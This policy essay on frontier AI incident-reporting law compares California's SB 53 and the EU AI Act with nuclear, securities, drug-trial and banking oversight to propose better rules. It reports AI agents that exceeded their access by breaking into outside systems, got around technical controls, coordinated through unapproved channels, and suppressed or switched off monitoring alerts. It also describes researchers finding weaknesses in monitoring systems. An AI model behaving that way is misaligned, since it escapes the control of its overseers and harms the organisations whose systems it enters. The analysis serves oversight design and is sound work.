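| EU code: framework and model report | AI Office | New framework or model | Normally by release for a model report | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
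| EU: incident report | AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office can demand documents | Officials must protect trade secrets | The same |

The fines in the EU rows are for breaking the Act. A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

### No equivalent federal law

Congress hasn't passed a law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks or report dangerous incidents, though listed companies must still tell investors about material risks. In December 2025, President Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal those laws. Under SB 53, Cal OES can allow developers to follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

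One proposal would have a federal testing body evaluate new models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the body couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The institute also warns that "critical safety incident" is hard to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and four years later the definition of a reportable attack still wasn't settled.

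### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, changes or gets into a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
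4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

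Suppose an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer, escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data. The developer probably doesn't have to report this unless the agent also deceived it, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage is below $1 billion. If the agent instead switched off one traffic light and a driver broke an arm as a result, the developer would have to report it.

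CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. That leaves out the fourth category, which can apply before anyone gets hurt and is the only part of the definition that works as an early warning. It depends on whether the model was being deceptive and whether its behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. Both are difficult to judge, and the company judges them first.

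### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing internal research models. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
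| 11 July | The attack began | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ended | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed reports | 46 |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | 128 |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out what had happened, and by then the victim had already disclosed the break-in. OpenAI told the public a day later. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

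If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering it. OpenAI announced the attack publicly two weeks before that date. The deadline runs from discovery, much like the four-day deadline for reporting hacks under securities law, so a company that monitors its agents less closely has longer to report what they do. In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Requiring this monitoring would address the weakness better than shortening the deadline would.

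California officials concluded that the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That seems right for the first three categories, since there were no reports of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

It is less clear whether the attack fell into the fourth category. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents could get around technical controls and work together through unapproved channels (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). That sounds like evidence of a higher catastrophic risk, but getting around a control isn't always the same as deceiving the people who set it up. The agents were also in a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception for tests applied. A regulator that wanted the report could have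 made a reasonable case for requiring it, but the law should make the question easier to settle.

A later case fits the fourth category better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a passage in the complaint about OpenAI's early October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply, and OpenAI would have had to report the behavior if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

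The EU's rules didn't clearly cover the Hugging Face attack either. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The code of practice is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If it applied here, OpenAI's report would have been due by 25 July.

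### Incidents that came out later

Other incidents took longer to become public, and some of their dates are less certain.

In May 2026, OpenAI's models were involved in an incident with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In June, they breached an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian one. The institute thinks this may be partly because it's unclear how far the reporting duty extends. It thinks officials should interpret the duty more broadly and give companies better reasons to report voluntarily.

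California's complaint says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. SB 53 has no category for this kind of harm. If an agent copied the medical records of a million people, its developer would have to report it only if the breach led to an injury or the agent had deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. Privacy laws may require the organisation that held the records to warn people, but it has to discover the breach first, and the developer may be the only company that knows about it.

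On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The announcement therefore came 91 to 120 days after the first breach, compared with 10 days for Hugging Face. The longer gap doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding anything, because a company may stay silent either to avoid bad publicity or because it hasn't checked its own logs. Only a regulator that can see when staff first learned of the breach can tell which is true.

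NPR reports that Meta has also found its AI systems got into places they shouldn't have. When California sued OpenAI, a company spokesperson said every major AI lab had found the same problem. If he is right, OpenAI's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because OpenAI has faced more scrutiny.

SB 53 didn't clearly require a report for any of the breaches described here. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from them, and the breaches that happened during tests might have fallen under the exception even if a model had been deceptive.

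### What the attorney general learned by asking

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. The complaint he filed on 16 November says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

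The number comes from the company, and IBTimes UK points out that it doesn't mean 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the cases may have been minor. Bonta also says OpenAI has provided little detail about most of them and has obstructed the investigation. OpenAI says it has cooperated with his office, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

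Even so, the figure shows how much the reporting rules missed. A company could lose control of its agents dozens of times and have no clear duty to report any of those incidents to Cal OES. The public learned the total because the state was already investigating an attack that Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed.

Bonta sued under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safety practices as well as running dangerous tests. It wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be

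80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

The court could count violations very differently. The state also wants it to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

### What regulators have done with the reports

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal it has set up, where developers and the public can submit reports in confidence. Cal OES must review every incident report from a developer, but can choose whether to review one from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES staff enter a lab, test a model or demand the unredacted version of a published document.

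The first public account of what Cal OES has received is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will go to the legislature and the governor every year and contain only anonymous, combined information. If developers reported only what the law requires, the first edition could show few or no incidents, even though AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems that year. The low number would then mainly reflect the law's narrow definition of an incident, much as a low count of violations at a nuclear plant can mean that its inspector missed them.

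The attorney general must publish a similar report on complaints from employees. In late 2025, his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new laws (Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025)). Without such staff, the state would struggle to judge whether a model had deceived its developer.

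Another agency, the California Department of Technology, has to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions each year. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it asks the public to comment on "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The yearly review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that caused the trouble in 2026, so the legislature would have to change that definition without a recommendation from the review.

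The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the Australian breach. It can now also demand documents and evaluate models itself. These powers matter more than the exact wording of the incident-reporting rules, because officials can ask about an event even if the company decided it didn't have to report it.

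### Voluntary promises and new rules for auditors

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic voluntarily committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, these evaluators could see problems before anyone writes a report. But they would be there by the company's consent, and the company could limit what they see.

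On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't binding, so a company that breaks its promises violates no law unless its statements about them mislead people.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to put both into effect faster than planned.

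Independence is a problem in such a small field. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Enron's auditor was under similar pressure, with far more money at stake.

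People who study these laws also move between companies and government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists contributors who have since gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES. This may help the state, which needs people who understand the technology. Research on bank examiners suggests that a job change alone doesn't show that someone has gone easy on a company.

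### Is SB 53 too weak or about right?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's basic approach. AI changes so fast that strict rules could soon be out of date, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims. They also accept that California will need to get enough information about serious incidents and get better at evaluating models.

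Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their own frameworks, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction has held up well, since in 2026 the state learned about the 80 losses of control through an investigation that followed a public scandal.

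Some critics blame the legislative process. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that the governor should have signed the earlier one. Audits might have caught the weak monitoring at OpenAI before July, but this is hard to know because auditors would have had to examine how the company tested unreleased models as well as the ones it sold.

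Others think the law's narrowness is a strength. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for requiring disclosure instead of rigid technical standards or permission before release. This leaves companies room to experiment and lets lawmakers base future rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones.

That is a good argument against requiring a licence for every model, but a weak one against wider incident reporting. Lawmakers can't respond to demonstrated risks if companies don't have to report them. The paperwork is also light, since an incident report needs only four short pieces of information. Even if all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had happened in one year, it would have filed about three reports every two weeks. The more serious worry is that officials would miss an important report among many trivial ones, as US nuclear regulators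 did before Three Mile Island.

Newsom now wants to go further. A state report published on 16 November recommends that companies report a wider range of incidents, including losses of control like the one in July (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026)). CalMatters reports that the recommendations would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Auditors would need a state licence and, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, would give regulators their unredacted findings.

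The wider definition would make more difference than the other changes to incident reporting. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within 48 hours of discovering it, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have changed much in that case. A shorter deadline could matter more when a company would rather keep quiet, though early reports will often be incomplete. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

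None of these recommendations has legal force yet. State legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

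## Which design features carry over to frontier AI

The older regimes answer the six questions from the first section in different ways.

| | Securities | Nuclear power | Drug trials | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the recipient? | Investors, mostly through analysts | The NRC; most event reports are also public | A public registry; drug regulators get the full file | Bank examiners |
| What is the trigger? | Fixed dates, listed events and the company's view of what is material | A licence application or a listed event | The start and end of a trial | Regular examinations and constant access |
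| Who verifies? | Auditors chosen by the company, with a public board inspecting the auditors | NRC engineers and resident inspectors | Registry staff look for gaps; FDA reviewers study the evidence for approval | Examiners who can read internal records |
| What stays secret? | Most facts that aren't material | Security details, trade secrets and industry peer reviews | Manufacturing details and patients' identities | Nearly all findings and ratings |
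| What is the sanction? | Lawsuits, fines and prison | Fines, prosecution or a shutdown | Rejection by journals; legal fines the FDA hasn't used | Formal orders and fines |
| Who can act? | Investors can sell or sue, and the SEC can sue | The NRC can refuse a licence or close a plant | The FDA can refuse approval | Supervisors can order changes |

A government could combine features from different industries, such as the nuclear industry's disclosure triggers and Europe's rules on redacting drug files, as long as the conditions that made each of them work also exist in AI.

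### Readers with expertise and power

NRC engineers can repeat an applicant's calculations, and the agency can refuse a licence. Most people couldn't judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good, and they couldn't stop the company from using the model. Detailed information about AI risks should therefore go first to a regulator with technical staff.

Those staff are expensive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts a good AI engineer's annual pay at roughly $1 million. Fifty would cost $50 million a year, a large sum for a state agency but a small one for a company like Anthropic.

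The regulator also needs the power to act on what it reads. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes letting senior federal officials order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would prevent a company from running a dangerous model during the court case, and a judge would still check the officials' decision. But the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which may be hard to produce for a new kind of danger.

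### Triggers the company can't interpret away

Nuclear operators report events on a list, so they have less room to decide that something doesn't matter. Engineers could write that list because they know how a reactor normally behaves. Nobody could list every way an AI model might go wrong, but a regulator could require reports of some events without first estimating the possible damage:

- a model gets into a computer system it had no permission to use;
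- a model turns off or evades monitoring;
- someone copies a model's weights without permission;
- a model reaches a level of dangerous ability named in the developer's safety framework.

The last trigger gives a company a reason to set that level too high. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that each developer state in its framework when it will notify the government, and that every framework meet federal minimum standards. The regulator would still need a general category for serious events that nobody had thought to list.

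The rule would also have to make companies monitor for these events, as OpenAI has suggested for California's law.

### Near misses

Reports of near misses became more useful after Three Mile Island, when the nuclear industry gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the job of advising all plants on what to learn from a mistake at one. AI developers could learn from one another in a similar way, because several have found their agents in systems they weren't supposed to access. But AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to help one another, since no law requires them to share the cost of a rival's accident.

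The number of reports could be a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and try to get around a restriction in one task out of 100,000. The company would then have 100 attempts to report a day, or 36,500 a year. A regulator could ask for a separate report on each successful attempt and a monthly count of those that fail.

Companies also need to know that reporting a small problem won't bring a large penalty. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that oversight of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while everyone formally followed procedure. An AI regulator could be lenient with a developer that promptly reports a near miss and fixes the cause, as the NRC usually is with minor violations that plant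 operators identify themselves.

### Registering tests in advance

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a dangerous ability and a test detects it 70% of the time. If the company runs the test five times, and the results are independent, its chance of getting at least one reassuring result is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

It could publish that result and leave out the others. If it had to register the test first, including the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure, the omission would be harder to hide.

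Drug trials are difficult to run in secret because regulators, funders and hospitals all know when one takes place (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). An AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers and register it the next day, after seeing the result. A registration requirement would therefore need a regulator who could inspect the developer's logs for runs made before registration.

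A registry of AI safety tests would also need an enforcer like the medical journals, which could refuse to publish unregistered trials. A government could fill that role by refusing to buy a model if the developer hadn't registered its main safety tests. Researchers should still be free to try new tests without registering each one, as long as they report any dangerous ability they find.

### Independent checks

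In 2001, the NRC relied on the Davis-Besse operator's account of its reactor lid when it could have asked for the photographs. An inspector could check an AI developer's claims more easily, by reading the logs of a test and rerunning the test on the same model.

Outsiders with access have already found problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

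It matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants government examiners to do all the checking at first. Later, if enough accredited private auditors became available, the developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This would weaken the developer's influence, but auditors might still depend on the same few companies for most of their work. Rerunning a flawed test also wouldn't correct its flaws, so the government would need people who can judge the tests themselves.

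### A public version and a full version

An AI regulator could check a developer's redactions before publication, as Europe's medicines agency does with drug companies' files. It would probably accept more redactions than the agency does, because a description of how a model got past a safeguard could help a criminal do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They would let companies delay publishing some facts, such as how an internal model is related to models already on sale. The regulator could set an end date for each redaction and make the company justify any extension.

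The rules should be public too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* argues that outsiders need to know what counts as a violation in AI, just as they do in banking. Bank supervisors publish their rating criteria but keep the ratings secret. An AI regulator could publish its standards while withholding the exact test questions, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

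### Rotating and reviewing the examiners

Rotating examiners, as the NRC does, is riskier in AI because an examiner who moves from one developer to another knows valuable secrets about the first company's research. Confidentiality rules can stop her from passing on documents, but she will still remember what she saw.

A safer option is a horizontal examination like the Fed's, in which one team might look at how every developer monitors its internal agents. The team would see which developers were falling behind on monitoring without learning much about how any of them trains its models.

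Banning examiners from taking jobs with developers for a few years after they leave would reduce one conflict of interest, but it would deter recruits, and most research on banking doesn't support the theory that regulators go easy on possible employers. Regular outside reviews of the examiners' work would be better. In banking, the detailed public reviews of supervision come after a failure, and an AI regulator should have its reviews done before one.

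### Automatic penalties

Medical journals could enforce trial registration almost automatically, and the same approach would suit AI duties that are equally easy to check. For example, a developer that missed a quarterly report could lose the right to sell new models to the government until it filed the report. A regulator can't automatically punish a company for hiding an event that nobody else knows about, so those cases would still need inspectors and whistleblowers.

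The penalty should be for failing to report, because a large automatic penalty for a bad test result would give companies a reason to run easier tests.

### Where the comparisons break down

The NRC can rate a broken pump by how much it raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. AI regulators would have to use things they can count, such as successful attacks in a test, and these counts may be a poor guide to the danger outside the test.

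Models also change quickly. President Trump's 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors was meant to speed up licensing, but an AI developer can train, use and replace a model in that time. A regulator would do better to concentrate on how a company monitors and tests its models, since those practices usually outlast any one model.

A rule that applies only when an AI model is released may come too late, because the developer can use the model for its own research as soon as training ends. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem, since a power company can't start up a reactor before they know about it.

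Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator can afford to supervise each one closely. But readers might be able to guess which company was behind an anonymized incident report, and with so few companies to compare, the regulator would find it harder to tell what was normal. Each company would also be rich enough to put a lot of political pressure on the regulator.

Finally, many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them. The nuclear industry could draw on engineers trained by the US Navy. Independent AI experts need access to the latest models and a lot of computing power just to keep up.

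### Would drug-style approval work?

Some of these problems are worse if a government wants to approve models as well as learn about them. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may take the next step. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator might refuse them. Drug companies also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they always have new products on the way.

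Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI. A drug is a particular molecule, while people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it isn't clear which of these changes should require a new approval. An abandoned drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

The FDA also knows a lot about what to look for, and its reviewers can measure how often a drug causes a harm such as liver damage by studying large numbers of patients. AI testers can't list every serious harm a model might cause or say how likely each one is, and they mostly test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

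Drug companies don't always carry out the studies they promise. Five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. AI developers could be harder to monitor than drug companies, although a very large training run needs so much computing power that it is difficult to hide completely.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. America's 1906 drug law let the government act against bad products only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked. Scientists got better at testing drugs over the same period. AI regulators could similarly learn from reporting rules, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that a catastrophe might happen before they had learned enough.

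That warning is the best reason to try approval early on a small scale. A government could start with one danger that testers can measure fairly well, such as hacking, and require companies to get permission before giving their most capable models wider access to outside systems. Companies would then have to answer the regulator's questions to get that permission. The risk is that officials would approve a dangerous model because it passed a weak test, and that people would then worry about it less.

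### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms must belong to it and fund it, and the SEC supervises it. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues for an AI version, mainly on the grounds that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it delays a model to make it safer. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose customers by being careful.

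Google has proposed a version of this idea, and Thomas cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another, which the SEC would oversee.

In Thomas's design, independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. The body would hire its own examiners, and developers would have to pass its safety tests before using a model, even internally. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the government supervisor could write one instead.

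Thomas tries to prevent capture, but new independent board members would need the support of a majority of the industry members, which could keep out people the companies have good reason to fear. With perhaps a dozen member companies, each would also have far more influence than a typical broker has over FINRA.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects instead that the 1934 securities law gave stock exchanges a lot of freedom to govern themselves, but Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over them in 1975. Courts also limit how much power a private body can use without government review. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Each added review makes a private body more accountable, but it also reduces the speed that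 was supposed to justify using one.

Cato would prefer several specialised bodies, each under an existing agency. One might test for cybersecurity risks and another for biological ones. This arrangement would suit a model built for a single purpose, but a general-purpose model would have to satisfy all of the bodies. It is also unclear which agency would be responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control.

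Either plan could give reports a more expert reader, but companies shouldn't see their rivals' filings. Thomas wants companies to lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. Those staff would have to work without access to the examiners' files.

### Continuous supervision

In 2014, the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight largest American bank groups. Peter Wills, a legal scholar, proposed similar supervision of frontier AI developers in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants an oversight team modelled on the Fed's. Twenty supervisors at each of five developers would cost about $100 million a year if each supervisor earned $1 million.

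The main advantage of a permanent team is that it can ask about a model while the company is still training it. The team can also follow up when an answer sounds wrong. Unexpected questions are harder to prepare for than a standard form, which a company can learn to fill in without revealing much.

Examiners identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but acted too slowly. AI examiners would have the same difficulty unless they had clear deadlines for turning findings into orders. They would also depend on company staff to tell them where to look in an enormous number of logs. If regulators held copies of a model, thieves would have another target, so examiners should do their most sensitive work on the company's premises.

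### A shared channel for the states

New York's AI office will be part of the state's financial regulator. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sending confidential AI reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

Sharing information between states takes little effort and addresses one of the failures before Three Mile Island, when a warning about one plant didn't reach the others. If New York and California each received part of the information about a problem, their staff could combine it.

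Sharing reports more widely also increases the chance of a leak, and every state would have to protect them equally well. California's law lets Cal OES share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but it isn't clear whether this includes agencies in other states. Sharing also won't improve a report that leaves out important facts.

### Disclosing internal use and automated research

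Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing four kinds of information about models that do important work inside a company: what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Their proposal also covers models sold to the public, because a model can be more dangerous when it has access to the company's own systems.

Some of the suggested questions are quite specific, such as how long a developer's models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. A regulator could use the answers to judge how far a mistake might spread before anyone noticed. The answers need checking, though, because an engineer who glances at a change for five seconds could count it as reviewed.

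The same information could help competitors. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving regulators the sensitive figures and publishing less exact ones.

Other proposals focus on how much AI contributes to building new AI. If models speed up research, a company's abilities could outgrow safety rules that officials update only occasionally. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants confidential reports on this every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. The company would make the first judgement about what is "material", which is also a problem in securities law. A fixed trigger would be better, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of research tasks that models complete without help.

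A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, track these trends. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill has support from both parties. Federal evaluators could request companies' own figures, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, but this power would be useful only if companies had to answer.

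*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours making most information of this kind public and reserving only the most sensitive parts for the government. Publishing the figures would let outside researchers look for mistakes. But companies could currently count "automated research" in different ways, which would make their figures as hard to compare as American colleges' crime figures. A regulator should settle on a common definition before publishing a ranking.

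### One dangerous test result under four rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer tests a model that only its own staff use. In 4 of 20 attempts, the model takes control of a simulated water treatment plant without help. The developer wants to release the model in June. The table shows what would happen if each older regime's main reporting rules applied to AI.

| Rule | What the company reports | To whom | When |
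|---|---|---|---|
| Securities-style | A description of the risk, if managers consider it material | Investors and the public | 10 May, in the quarterly report |
| Nuclear-style | A phone call, then a full account of the causes and remedies | Regulator; most of the full account becomes public | 1 March for the call; 30 April for the account |
| Trial-style | The test plan, then the results | Public registry | Before the test starts; results by 1 March 2028 |
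| Bank-style | Whatever examiners ask to see | Examiners only | Possibly within days |

Under the securities rule, managers might not disclose a dangerous test result because they expect other people to bear most of the damage from an attack. Adding such results to the list of urgent events would help only partly. The report would be due four business days after managers decided the result was material, so they could delay it by taking longer to decide.

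The nuclear rule is much faster. A US operator has eight hours to phone the NRC after finding a plant in a condition that its safety analysis didn't cover and that seriously reduces safety. An AI regulator who got a similar call could ask whether staff should stop using the model that day. A company might argue that it didn't need to call because its safety framework had already allowed for the model's ability, so the rule should name the test score that triggers a call.

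Under the trial rule, the company would have had to state in advance how many successful attacks counted as a failure. It couldn't then run a second test and conceal the first. But the results might not appear until nine months after the model's release. Drug companies must also warn the FDA within 15 days when laboratory tests suggest a significant risk to people in a trial. A similar AI rule would require a private warning by about 16 March.

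Bank-style examiners might read about the test in an internal safety report before managers had decided what it meant. They could tell the company to restrict the model, but the public normally wouldn't find out if they did.

A combined rule could require the company to phone the regulator on 1 March and let examiners compare the test logs with the registered plan that week. The regulator could then decide what the company had to fix before June, and the company would publish a summary of the result before releasing the model. The company would also have to report separately to shareholders if the release was late enough to hurt sales.
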